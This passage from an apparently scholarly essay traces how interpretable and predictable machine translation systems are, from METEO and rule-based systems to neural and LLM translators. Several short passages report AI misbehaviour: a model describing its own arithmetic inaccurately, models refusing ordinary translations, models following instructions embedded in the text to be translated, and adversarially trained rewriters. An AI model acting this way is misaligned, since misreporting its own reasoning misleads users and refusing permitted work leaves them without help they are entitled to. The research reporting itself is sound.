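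Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared attention with the output of a standard word alignment program in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). Attention agreed with the program for more than 70% of words in five translation directions, but for only about 15% from German to English. In that direction, the largest weight was usually one position away from the expected word. This can happen because the encoder mixes information about neighbouring words into each hⱼ before the decoder computes its weights, so the numbers stored for one word can contain a lot of information about the next.

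Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar tested the explanation more directly in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They changed the attention weights in a German-English system and checked whether it still produced the same words. It kept 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", and 21% of content words. If the system writes "the" whatever the attention weights are, the original weights can't explain why it wrote "the". Attention looks like a better explanation for content words, since most of them changed.

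Outside translation, Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights could often lead a text classifier to nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that this does not rule out attention as an explanation, because a prediction can have more than one adequate explanation. That seems fair, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know what a particular system did.

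A large weight may also matter little if the numbers it multiplies are tiny. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed this out in 2020 and suggested looking at the size of the product. Researchers who study translation in language models have since adopted this approach.

Attention does reflect grammatical structure. A transformer computes many sets of attention weights, each in a unit called a head. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of BERT, a transformer that Google trained on plain text. Some heads linked verbs to their direct objects, nouns to their determiners, or prepositions to their objects with accuracy above 75%, although nobody had programmed these relations. But a head can follow a grammatical relation without affecting the output much, so researchers have to interfere with the network to measure the head's effect.

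### Changing the network to see what happens

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Bau and colleagues trained several translation networks separately and looked for neurons, the individual units in a network, that behaved alike in all of them. Some of these neurons tracked verb tense, and others tracked gender or number. By setting the neurons' values by hand, the researchers could often change a translation from past to present tense. They had less success with gender and number, which may depend on many neurons at once.

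In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Voita, Sennrich and Titov divided the influence on each new word between the source sentence and the words already written, so that the shares add up to 1. When they gave the decoder the beginning of an unrelated sentence, some networks made less use of the source and continued the unrelated text. This can produce a hallucination, which is fluent output with little or no basis in the source. A low source share is therefore a useful warning sign. It would not have helped with "strike", which does come from the German word *Streichen* but translates the wrong meaning of it.

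### Inside large language models

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent work on how language models translate. It covers openly available models from three families, including Google's Gemma 3, in 20 translation directions. The researchers gave a model five sample translations followed by a new sentence, and then spoiled the samples in one of two ways. They either translated the samples into a mixture of other languages, to hide which language the output should be in, or kept the right language but replaced the sample translations with unrelated sentences, to hide that the task was translation.

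They then repaired one attention head at a time. While the model processed the spoiled prompt, they replaced the head's output with its average output for good prompts, and measured

Δ = log p(right word, with the head repaired) − log p(right word, without the repair)

If a repair raised the probability of the right word from, say, 0.1 to 0.4, Δ would be log 4, or about 1.4. For most heads, Δ was close to zero. Only 5 to 10 heads, less than 1% of the total by the researchers' estimate, made a marked difference, and these were largely the same in every translation direction. The heads that carried the choice of language were mostly different from those that carried the instruction to preserve the meaning.

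The researchers confirmed this in two further experiments. First, they gave Gemma a sentence with no samples and no instruction to translate. When they added the average outputs of about 1% of each kind of head, it translated about as well as when told to. Second, they switched off the top 1% of language heads. Gemma could no longer keep to the right language when translating from English, and it mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote English without the language heads, presumably because it had learned mostly from English text, but its translations were much worse without the meaning heads. Switching off the same number of random heads did far less damage.

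The researchers also converted the heads' outputs into the nearest items in the model's vocabulary. For English to French, the top language head of a smaller Gemma model gave "French", "à", "pour" and "Quebec", all clearly related to French. The top meaning head gave "Pérez", "Pokémon" and word fragments in several scripts. Researchers can show that this head matters and can transfer its output from one pair of languages to another, but these vocabulary items don't show what meaning the output carries.

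An earlier study, *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also found that under 5% of heads did most of the translating. The researchers sorted these heads by whether they focused on the source word, on markers such as the name of the target language, or on neighbouring words. They also traced the word "book" as the model translated it from German and Russian into Chinese. In the middle layers, the numbers were closest to those for the English word, so the researchers suggested that the model translates by way of English. Others have seen similar signs of English in the middle layers.

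But Zhang and colleagues used only single words that the model already translated correctly, so their results can't explain an error or show how the model handles a verb in two pieces. The two studies' findings also match only in part. When Lasnier and colleagues examined the same model, they classified four of the earlier study's top five heads as language heads, but found that its top-ranked head had almost no effect. Which heads look important depends on what the researchers hide from the model. McDermott's warning applies here too, since people gave a unit the name "translation head" after one kind of test.

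Neither study measures how much of a model's translation process it explains. They locate something like the controls that start translation and select the language. Once the model is translating, the other 99% of the heads and the rest of the network still determine the words, so they would be the source of "strike".

Anthropic's researchers have come closer to tracing individual outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they replaced parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute network built from features, which are units that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness in all three, along with others specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", the answers changed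 to the words for "cold".

This gives insight into how a model can carry meaning between languages, although the task was not translation. The researchers reported that their method produced a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of the computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. Explaining a quarter of a set of fairly short prompts is also a much smaller achievement than explaining a quarter of everything the model does.

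It is quicker to ask a chatbot why it chose a word. The same research gives a reason not to trust the answer, though it may well sound like a linguist's note. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

### Reading a part, explaining an output, knowing the whole

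Someone may be able to read part of a system, explain one of its outputs, or know what the whole system will do, without being able to do the other two. A developer can understand every word of Apertium's noun-adjective rule and still wrongly expect it to apply to *el valle verde*. Knowles explained "by a vein" without having read any part of SYSTRAN's Russian analysis. An engineer who works out why a phrase-based system chose "the strike" learns little about how it will translate the next sentence, where the numbers will be different.

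Verifying a system requires knowing how the whole system behaves, or at least that some property holds for every input. Rule-based systems offered a little of this knowledge. Apertium's manual recommends that developers regularly expand the source dictionary into all its word forms, run them all through the later stages of the system, and search the results for #, @ and /, the symbols that mark failures. If there are none, the developer knows that the system can produce some translation for every word form in its dictionary.

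This test is possible because the explicit dictionary provides a finite list of inputs and the program prints a symbol when it can't find something. A neural system accepts any string of letters and normally produces fluent text, so a developer has no such list to work through and no symbols to search for. But the test covers only single words and detects only missing or duplicate forms. There is no complete list of sentences, and SYSTRAN printed "by a vein" without any symbol to mark the error.

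## Could people predict where each kind would go wrong?

A user may want to know which kinds of sentence a translation system tends to get wrong, how often it fails, or whether it will fail on the sentence they want to translate. Schottmüller and Nivre's test showed that Google's statistical system got about 41% of split German verbs wrong. That is useful, but someone about to translate Mr Muschler's question could conclude only that the chance of a correct verb was a bit better than even.

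The evidence suggests that rule-based systems made more predictable errors than neural ones only in some areas. The rule-based system Lucy was easy to predict on grammar that its rule writers had covered completely, but elsewhere Google's neural system was about as predictable. Neural translation also introduced some new failures, which are rare in the major languages, and it is very hard to predict which sentences will cause them.

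### Lucy and Google on 777 test items

The question about Mr Muschler comes from a set of 777 German items that Burchardt and colleagues ran through seven systems, including Lucy and the two versions of Google Translate. Each item tests one feature of grammar or vocabulary. A translation counts as correct if it handles that feature properly, even if it contains other errors. The table gives the share of correct translations.

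| Feature tested | Items | Google phrase-based | Google neural | Lucy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb tense, aspect and mood | 529 | 59% | 80% | 91% |
| Questions and links between distant words | 66 | 12% | 79% | 62% |
| Idioms and other fixed expressions | 42 | 14% | 36% | 7% |
| Subordinate clauses | 36 | 22% | 58% | 50% |
| The objects and cases a verb requires | 32 | 16% | 50% | 44% |
| Names and technical terms | 25 | 48% | 48% | 40% |
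| Function words | 19 | 5% | 68% | 21% |
| Ambiguous words | 17 | 12% | 35% | 42% |
| Composition, including split verbs | 11 | 27% | 73% | 55% |
| **All items** | 777 | 46% | 73% | 75% |
| **All except verb tense, aspect and mood** | 248 | 18% | 58% | 42% |

The last row is recalculated from the published figures. Lucy scored slightly higher overall because it did better on verb forms, which make up 68% of the items. (The paper's text gives their share as about a third, but its table lists 529 verb-form items.) German has a limited number of tenses and moods, so a linguist can list all the combinations, and rule writers had done so. For example, Lucy correctly translated *Ich hätte nicht lesen gedurft* ("I would not have been allowed to read"), while Google's neural system produced "I should not have read".

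Without the items that test verb forms, Lucy falls well behind Google's neural system. The same happens from English into German, where Lucy leads 83% to 76% on all 820 items but trails about 47% to 59% without the 600 that test verb forms. Burchardt and colleagues warned readers not to pick an overall winner, because the mix of items does not match ordinary text. Their warning also applies to the recalculated figures, because the remaining items are another arbitrary mix.

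Someone who knew how the three systems worked could have predicted a fair amount of this table, including Lucy's verb score. Phrase-based translation works with short runs of words, so its 12% on distant links is unsurprising. Lucy got only 3 of the 42 fixed expressions right, as expected of a system that translates piece by piece unless someone has entered the whole expression. It translated *in den sauren Apfel beißen* as "bite in the acid apple", and the neural systems gave roughly the same translation. Both phrase-based systems in the test correctly gave "bite the bullet", presumably because the whole phrase was in their training texts.

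Google's neural system got 36% of fixed expressions right and its phrase-based predecessor 14%, although phrase-based systems store whole phrases and might be expected to do best on them. Lucy came first on ambiguous words, but this had little to do with its design. Burchardt and colleagues called the result more or less accidental, because the preferred readings in Lucy's dictionary happened to be the ones these few items required. A developer could probably have predicted which reading Lucy would choose by checking the dictionary. That is an advantage of a readable system, but it helps only with the words that somebody thinks to look up.

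The type of system is also a rough guide at best. On questions and distant links, the three neural systems from research groups scored between 36% and 55%, compared with Google's 79%. In the English-German test, the successes of Google's neural system correlated more strongly with Lucy's (0.55) than with those of the two other neural systems (0.29 and 0.33), though these correlations rest on small numbers. Burchardt and colleagues also explained the scores after seeing them, which is easier than forecasting them.

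### Weak spots that come back

People can forecast the kinds of errors a system will make from its past errors, without any theory of the system. Macketanz, Avramidis and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Translation*, used past errors to help choose the features for a test of computer helpdesk texts. A linguist looked for recurring errors in the output of several systems, and professional translators listed errors they expected in technical texts. The resulting features included commands, compounds and quotation marks. In one sentence with the command "slide left", the phrase-based system treated "slide" as a noun, and the neural system left the verb out.

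Three years later, Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues at the same research centre ran a much larger test, described in *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020). They gave 5,514 items covering 107 features to the 11 German-English systems in that year's WMT contest. Negation was nearly solved, at 97% accuracy. Most systems got only about 20% of the idioms right, and about 26% of sentences like *Sie trinkt die Tasse leer* (literally "She drinks the cup empty"), an example that none of them translated correctly. Accuracy on modal verbs in the pluperfect, which are closely related to the "allowed to read" sentence, ranged from 2% to 51%. Idioms and these other constructions had also been weak spots the year before, so anyone who had read the 2019 results could have predicted these failures.

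Some weaknesses were specific to one system. One commercial service, for instance, removed all quotation marks. Nobody could have predicted this just from knowing that the service used a neural network, but a user would discover it within minutes.

This pattern continues with large language models. Kocmi and colleagues report that in 2025 the best systems still had trouble with non-standard spelling and slang, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, grammatical gender. Transcribed speech was the hardest type of text. Users can use these findings to decide where to be careful, but not to predict which idiom will be mistranslated.

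### Fewer errors, but more scattered

*Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) compared the two designs on 100 sentences of English news translated into Croatian. Two annotators marked the faulty words in each translation, and the neural system's translations had 54% fewer.

The mix of errors changed too. Croatian words must agree with each other in case, number and gender, and someone who knew that phrase-based systems work with short runs of words could have expected them to make agreement errors. These made up about 37% of the phrase-based system's faulty words but only 22% of the neural system's. The share of plain mistranslations, which can affect almost any word, rose from 29% to 42%. So the neural system made far fewer errors, but someone who knew Croatian grammar would have been somewhat worse at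 guessing what kind would come next.

The annotators also marked more omissions in the neural system's output (49) than in the phrase-based system's (35), although the neural system did better on most other types of error. They agreed less often about the neural system's errors, with a score of 0.44 against 0.56 for the phrase-based system's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Errors are hard to predict when two trained people don't both recognise them as errors. All these results come from 100 sentences in one language pair, so the exact shares matter less than the direction of the change.

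### Hallucination

Rule-based and phrase-based systems build their output from entries for the words in the source, so even a terrible translation usually has some traceable link to the text. A neural decoder can ignore the source and follow its own earlier words instead, as some did when Voita, Sennrich and Titov gave them openings unrelated to the source. The result may be fluent text about something else, called a detached hallucination, or the same phrase repeated, called an oscillatory hallucination.

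The hallucination rate depends heavily on the language. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, examined M2M-100, a family of neural systems that translate among 100 languages. The average rate between English and languages with little translated text ranged from 11% for the largest system to 15% for the smallest. A few very bad language pairs pushed these averages up, and the median was below 3%. The largest system produced no hallucinations between English and the best-supported languages, and the smallest produced them for 0.025% of sentences.

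Three of their results suggest how hallucinations arise. Some hallucinations contained abusive language, and the researchers found exactly the same sentences among the "translations" in the web data that the training set came from. Systems that shared training data also tended to hallucinate on the same sentences, so switching to another system in the family often didn't help. Finally, a small related system with a much shorter decoder hallucinated far less, at 2.4% for the poorly supported languages, perhaps because a weak decoder has to rely more on the source. But this system had also seen equal amounts of text for every language pair, so the shorter decoder may not be the only reason.

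Hallucinations have become very rare for major languages. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used two systems to translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector flagged 1.743% of the translations from NLLB, a conventional neural system, and 0.127% of those from ALMA, a language model adapted for translation.

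That fourteenfold difference is mostly due to Chinese, which accounts for 38,302 of NLLB's 41,216 hallucinations. In the other four languages together, NLLB had 2,914 and ALMA had 802, a ratio of less than four to one. The rates also depend on how strict the detector is, and a looser setting raised ALMA's to about 1%. Still, the result contradicts the same paper's introduction, which says that systems based on language models are more prone to hallucination. Training ALMA further on examples of its own hallucinations then cut its rate by 96%.

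The researchers also looked for features of the source sentence that could serve as a warning. Quotation marks raised the risk for Chinese, Czech and Russian, but had no clear effect for German or Icelandic. In one set of sentences, 47 led to hallucinations in German and 2,178 in Chinese, but only 7 did so in both. Tang and colleagues concluded that the source sentences show no strong pattern across languages. That seems right, although chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one sentence. Some sentences are riskier than others, but failure in Chinese only weakly predicts failure in German.

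Language models still hallucinate widely in languages with little text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes translations into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. In many cases a model's output for an entire set of medical conversations was unrelated to the source. Many of the invented passages had religious themes, and some contained misinformation or violent language. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) describes a subtler problem in Irish, where open language models invent words. A user can predict that translation is dangerous in such languages, and in the worst cases that a given sentence will fail, because nearly all sentences do.

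### Additions, refusals and replies

Language models have also brought failures that don't fit the older definition of hallucination. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) uses "hallucination" for any failure to follow the instruction to translate, including output in the wrong language and refusals. Rates from studies that define hallucination this broadly are not comparable with those for M2M-100, because the broader definition covers more kinds of failure.

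*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) classifies the extra material that language models add to translations. Vasileva and Sim work for the translation company Language Weaver and drew partly on problems that its staff and customers had reported. The most obvious additions are introductions such as "Translation into Italian:". The hardest to detect are a few plausible words inside an otherwise correct sentence. In one example, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch one about North Korea's programme. The guess may well be correct, but the source sentence names no country. Vasileva and Sim did not count all additions as errors, because human translators sometimes make such things explicit for their readers too.

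They also found models that declined to translate obscene or threatening sentences, or text they identified as copyrighted. Asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one model responded that a fraction needed no translation, then offered a translation. Guerreiro and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in 2023, when ChatGPT once replied that a sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese because it was in English.

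These failures all stem from the design: a language model receives the request to translate and the text itself as one sequence of words, and nothing in the network strictly separates them. If the text contains a question or an instruction, the model may answer or follow it when the user wanted only a translation. METAL might translate a question badly, but it could not fail in this way because it contained nothing that could answer questions.

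People can foresee some of these failures, for example that swear words may trigger a refusal. Chance also matters, because chatbots normally pick each word partly at random. Most of ChatGPT's hallucinations in the 2023 study disappeared when the researchers asked again. In such cases, even someone with a complete description of the model and the sentence could predict only the probability of failure.

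### Small changes to the source

A prediction for one sentence is more useful if it also holds for very similar sentences. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, tested this with about 10,000 variations on sentences from the WMT contests, in German and English. They deleted a common adverb, inserted a common word, raised a number by one to five, or changed "he" to "she". The new sentences were still correct and nearly always sensible, so the rest of the translation should have stayed the same.

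It often changed. In one German sentence about a coach accident, they replaced 43 elderly passengers with 45:

| Number in the source | Part of the translation |
|---|---|
| 43 | a coach with 43 senior citizens as passengers |
| 45 | a 45-year-old coach as a passenger |

Annotators looked at 400 of the variations. The change affected translation quality in 26% of cases for an older type of neural network and in 19% for a transformer. Quality sometimes improved. For example, adding *sehr* ("very") before the second adjective in *Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden* ("I am relieved and humble") corrected the translation of *erleichtert* from "easier" to "relieved", although adding it before the first adjective did not.

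Spelling errors can have worse effects. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes 2,200 English-to-Chinese hallucinations that researchers produced by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting an extra one. In every case the system had translated the original sentence without hallucinating. Guerreiro and colleagues tried similar changes and found almost no connection between the quality of the original translation and the risk of a hallucination after the change. A good translation of one sentence is therefore weak evidence that the system won't hallucinate on a nearly identical one, though such hallucinations affected well under 1% of sentences on average.

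In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that recent multilingual systems and language models handle spelling errors, abbreviations and similar noise far better than earlier neural systems, even those that do equally well on clean text. None of the open models they studied had been specially trained for this. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typing errors still lowered the performance of 18 open language models, large and small. Translation from English was usually less affected than translation into English.

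Small changes to a sentence could also affect rule-based translations unexpectedly. Most rule-based systems would presumably have treated 43 and 45 alike, because a rule can refer to numbers as a class. But an extra word can change which of Apertium's rules matches the longest run of words, or which of METAL's trees gets the highest score, and then the whole translation may change. Unlike with a neural system, a developer could find out exactly why the translation changed.

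### Programs that forecast difficulty

Researchers have also trained programs to predict, from the source text alone, how well systems will translate it. Proietti and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, compared several of these with simpler methods, using human ratings from the 2024 WMT contest. They measured how well each method ranked the texts from hard to easy for a given system. Leaving ties aside, their measure, Kendall's τ, is

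τ = (pairs of texts in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. They averaged the result over systems and languages.

| Method | τ | Pairs in the right order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the words | −0.04 | 48% |
| GPT-4o's opinion, without the target language | 0.077 | 54% |
| Length of the text | 0.121 | 56% |
| Best trained program, Sentinel | 0.182 | 59% |
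| Best possible single ranking | 0.224 | 61% |

Sentinel beats the other practical methods in the table, but a coin toss would get 50%. The researchers calculated the last row using the human ratings, and no method that gives each text one score for all systems and languages could do much better, because systems have trouble with different texts. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 agreed most closely among the four systems compared, and their τ was only 0.221. A program built for one system and language pair could in principle exceed the limit shown in the last row.

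Some of the harder texts look hard to a human reader, such as a long letter with quotations inside quotations, but others look easy. "City get a nice easy draw at home" has eight common words, yet a translator must know that City is a football club and that a draw here decides whom it will play.

Difficulty estimates are still useful for choosing among many texts. Kocmi and colleagues used a newer version of Sentinel to make the 2025 contest harder by keeping the news, speech and social media texts with the worst predicted scores. An editor with thousands of documents could use it to decide which to check first.

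Sentinel can rate a rewritten text as harder to translate when it isn't. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (September 2026), Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that they would be harder to translate. When they rewarded it for lowering Sentinel's score, the score fell, but two neural systems translated the new texts slightly better than the originals, according to an automatic measure of quality.

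Zogaj and colleagues had more success when they rewarded the model for poor scores on actual translations. Average translation quality then fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rewritten English texts contained fewer grammatical errors than before. The texts also used phrases such as "low key", "real deal" and "dead set" much more often. Idioms were already a known weakness in 2017, so this result was at least partly predictable.

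### Betting on the next sentence

Burchardt and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the belief that rule-based errors were easier to predict. Suppose someone knows each system's score for every feature in the first table and has to predict whether the system will get each item right. The best strategy is to predict that it will if its score for that feature is above 50%, and that it won't if the score is below.

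| System | Bets won on verb forms | Bets won on all other items |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 91% | 65% |
| Google neural | 80% | 65% |
| Google phrase-based | 59% | 82% |

Lucy is the most predictable of the three systems on verb forms, but on everything else it is no more predictable than Google's neural system. The phrase-based system is the most predictable there because it nearly always fails, so predictability alone isn't very useful. These figures somewhat overstate how predictable all three systems are, because the predictions were based on the same items used to score them. The categories are also broad, and a developer who could read Lucy's dictionary and rules might have predicted its results correctly more often.

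It was arguably easier to predict what kind of error a rule-based system would make than where it would make it. Someone who knew the source language could expect a wrong dictionary sense, an idiom translated literally or a phrase attached to the wrong word, and could usually see afterwards which word had caused the error. SYSTRAN translated a residential zone as "by a vein", but it could not have turned a conversation with a doctor into a passage about religion.

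## Did predictability come from the rules or from a narrow subject?

METEO, the best-known success of rule-based translation, began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French in 1977. Its rules were readable, but its subject was also unusually easy, so its success alone doesn't show that rules make a system dependable. Other projects help separate the effect of the rules from that of the subject. METEO's designers tried similar rules on a harder subject, and later researchers translated the same forecasts without any grammar.

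### Weather by grammar

By 1973 a research group at the University of Montreal had an experimental English-French system for general text. Its grammars were unfinished but already so big that no computer could load the whole program into memory, according to *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* (Kittredge, 1981). The group therefore looked for a more restricted kind of language, and a government translator suggested weather forecasts.

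Forecasters wrote in telegraphic style, for example "RAIN TODAY ENDING LATE THIS AFTERNOON". Nearly all their sentences fell into five types. The most important type followed this pattern:

(weather condition) (change in the condition) (place) (time)

Only the first part was required, and it had to contain a word that the dictionary marked as a weather condition, such as "rain", "sunny" or "cloudiness".

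METEO rejected any sentence with an unknown word, an ambiguous construction or grammar outside its rules. It sent the whole sentence in English to a translator's screen, and the translator typed the French. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that METEO translated about 80% of its input without human help. The weather translation office gave it only suitable kinds of bulletin, about 11,000 of the 18,000 words that arrived each day, so METEO translated roughly half of what the office received.

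Most of the rejected sentences had faulty punctuation, spacing or layout. Unusual grammar was the rarest cause of rejection, but it tended to occur in dangerous weather, when forecasters dropped the telegraphic style. One bulletin from Winnipeg included the sentence "Persons in or near this area should be on the lookout". METEO's grammar did not cover verbs like "should", so a person translated the warning.

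It is harder to say how often METEO mistranslated the sentences it accepted. At first translators only made spot checks, and Thouin thought it unwise that they could not correct accepted sentences. In 1985 Macklovitch compared 1,257 sentences from a later version with the final published text and found that 11% differed, leaving aside errors in the English. *From the Real World to Real Words* (Langlais, Leplus and colleagues, 2005) describes this test but doesn't say whether the 11% includes sentences METEO had rejected. If it doesn't, translators were changing about one accepted sentence in nine, though some changes may have been stylistic.

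### Similar rules, harder text

The Montreal group's next system, AVIATION, translated aircraft maintenance manuals. Like its predecessor, it used a dictionary, a grammar and transfer rules, and could not analyze some sentences. But the manuals used tens of thousands of technical terms, and a linguist could take several months to write a thousand dictionary entries. The manuals also contained phrases like "wing fold logic tree diagram". Five nouns in a row can be grouped in pairs in 14 ways, and the program had to find the right one.

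Independent evaluators tested AVIATION on manuals about hydraulic systems. It translated slightly more than half of the sentences, titles and labels. Correcting its output took at least twice as long as correcting a human translator's first draft, and machine translation with correction cost over 18 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human work. AVIATION was a prototype, and Kittredge believed most of its problems had known solutions. Still, METEO's dependability did not carry over to a harder subject, even though the same group used the same general method.

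METEO did not fully carry over to American weather forecasts either. *"Specialized" Machine Translation* (Chandioux and Grimaila, 1996) describes a version that the company maintaining METEO built for the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. American forecasters wrote so differently from Canadian ones that the company could not simply transfer its Canadian grammar. METEO's subject was therefore even narrower than weather, because it was limited to the way one country's forecasters wrote about weather. The company went through nine versions of the new grammar during the Games. One forecaster had started writing "tommorrow", and within days forecasters had shortened "Georgia Horse Park" to "GHP". Chandioux and Grimaila call the translations "near perfect (93.2%)" without explaining the figure, and bilingual meteorologists corrected the output.

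### The same forecasts without grammar

Langlais and colleagues used methods that learn from examples to do METEO's task. They had more than four million sentence pairs from Canadian forecasts, with a vocabulary of only about 10,000 words.

The simplest system was a translation memory. It looked up each English sentence and returned the most frequent earlier translation or, if it found no exact match, a translation of the most similar sentence. This worked because forecasters often repeat themselves. In a sample used for development, 83% of the sentences had already occurred word for word in the training texts.

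The table compares the memory with a phrase-based statistical system and two improved versions. The second column gives the share of sentences that differed in any way from the published French.

| System | Different from published text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 23% | 0.88 |
| Phrase-based | 32% | 0.84 |
| Phrase-based, with a neural network choosing among its best outputs | 25% | 0.87 |
| Memory for known sentences, improved phrase-based system for the rest | 21% | 0.90 |

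The best result, 21%, looks worse than METEO's 11%, but people who checked a sample of the differing translations found 77% of them acceptable. That would leave only about 5% of all sentences with a bad translation. Nobody adjusted METEO's figure in the same way, so we can't tell from these figures which system was better. They still show that a program with no knowledge of grammar could come close to METEO on this subject.

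The phrase-based statistical system was much weaker on sentences that had not occurred in its training texts. Its output for these differed from the published translation 67% of the time. Much of its overall success came from test sentences that repeated ones in the training texts.

The learned systems also benefited from METEO's rules. Most of the French in their training texts probably came from METEO, and 89% of the English sentences had only one translation. Human translators would presumably have varied their wording more, giving the systems less consistent examples to learn from.

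### Warnings and hurricanes

METEO could not translate weather warnings, and in 2005 people still translated them by hand. *Designing a machine translation system for Canadian weather warnings* (Gotti, Langlais and Lapalme, 2013) describes a statistical system for translating them. By 2024 the government was drafting the translations with a tool based entirely on earlier bulletins and alerts. Specialist translators corrected every draft, day and night, and had two minutes or less for 90% of the most urgent jobs.

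Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024) prints some of the drafts beside the English. These examples come from a bulletin about Hurricane Lee:

| English | Meaning of the French draft |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Lee | hurricane winds |
| This timing and location will likely change | will probably change to rain |
| These bands [of heavy rain] | these bands of snow |
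| indirectly related to the hurricane | directly related to the hurricane |

Some of these errors seem to come from patterns in ordinary forecasts, where the weather often does change to rain and bands are often bands of snow. A narrow subject helps a learned system while the text is routine, but when the text is unusual, the same training can produce a confident sentence about snow in a September hurricane. The tool did much better on a snowfall warning, whose translation needed only modest changes.

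The drafts also contain misspelt English words, such as "intermitently" and "exand", in the middle of French sentences. METEO would have rejected a sentence containing either word. In the same document, Environment Canada asked suppliers how they would detect unknown words and unusual phrasing, so that people could check suspicious texts. METEO had been rejecting sentences for those reasons since 1977.

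The US National Weather Service already publishes translations from neural systems. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service began with Spanish hurricane bulletins at its Puerto Rico office, where forecasters corrected the system's drafts sentence by sentence. If a new sentence exactly matched one that people had already reviewed, the software reused the approved translation, much as Langlais's translation memory did. Forecasters then had an hour to edit the bulletin before it went out. The time needed for one type of cyclone bulletin fell from 45–60 minutes to 5–7 minutes.

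By 2023 the software's "word prediction accuracy" for these bulletins had reached 99%. This measures how well its suggestions matched the forecasters' edits, so it doesn't mean that 99% of sentences were right.

The service has since expanded, and 31 offices issue warnings in up to 12 languages, according to *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026). The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations* page describes an experimental website where models translate bulletins automatically in near real time. A second AI system translates each translation back into English, and software compares the result with the original to show staff which products and languages need more training. For these translations, people apparently do most of their checking before the system goes into use or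 after publication.

### Restricting what authors write

Canadian forecasters happened to write in a narrow style, but a company can also require one by adopting a controlled language, which limits authors to approved words and sentence patterns. Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, adopted one for its manuals in the 1990s, along with a rule-based translation system from Carnegie Mellon University. A checking program flags sentences that break the limits. If a sentence has two possible meanings, the program can prompt the author to choose one, and that choice applies to every target language.

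This moves work from translators to authors, who may not welcome it. Many of METEO's rejections occurred because forecasters ignored writing rules their service already had. Thouin concluded that stricter rules made to suit the machine would have been a mistake.

Grammatical Framework, a programming language for writing multilingual grammars, gives such restricted text a stronger kind of check. The computer scientist Aarne Ranta and his colleagues have developed it since 1998. A grammar in this framework has an abstract part, which defines trees for what people can express, and a concrete part for each language, which turns the trees into sentences. *Embedded Controlled Languages* (2014) uses the example of a tree for a person's age. For Anna, who is 30, it might be

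aged(Anna, 30)

The English part turns this into "Anna is 30 years old" and the French part into *Anna a 30 ans*, literally "Anna has 30 years". To translate, the program finds a tree *t* that produces the English sentence and then generates French from it:

English(*t*) = source sentence

French(*t*) = translation

*Explainable Machine Translation* (Ranta, 2017) calls such trees certificates. Anyone who has the grammar can run both steps and confirm that the two sentences come from the same tree. The check doesn't depend on how the tree was found, so even a tree found by a lucky guess can be a valid certificate.

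The certificate proves that the translation is correct according to the grammar, but the grammar could be wrong. The certificate also can't show that the program chose the meaning the author intended. For example, a grammar could contain one tree in which Mr Muschler stops painting and another in which he stops crossing things out. Both trees would produce the same German question, and both English translations would have valid certificates.

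If a sentence has no tree, the program can't translate it. Most users of a general translation service would find that annoying, and Ranta (2013), in *Hybrid Interlingual Machine Translation*, lists the ability to handle any input as a virtue of statistical systems. *Abstract Syntax as Interlingua*, by Ranta, Angelov and colleagues, describes how his group has also extended the framework to less restricted text.

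### Close languages

Rule-based translation is also still used between very similar languages. The text can be about almost anything, but the program has less to change. Wikipedia's translation tool has offered Apertium, a rule-based system, for pairs such as Spanish and Catalan. A Norwegian news agency, Nynorsk Pressekontor, has used it to translate Bokmål into Nynorsk, the other written standard of Norwegian.

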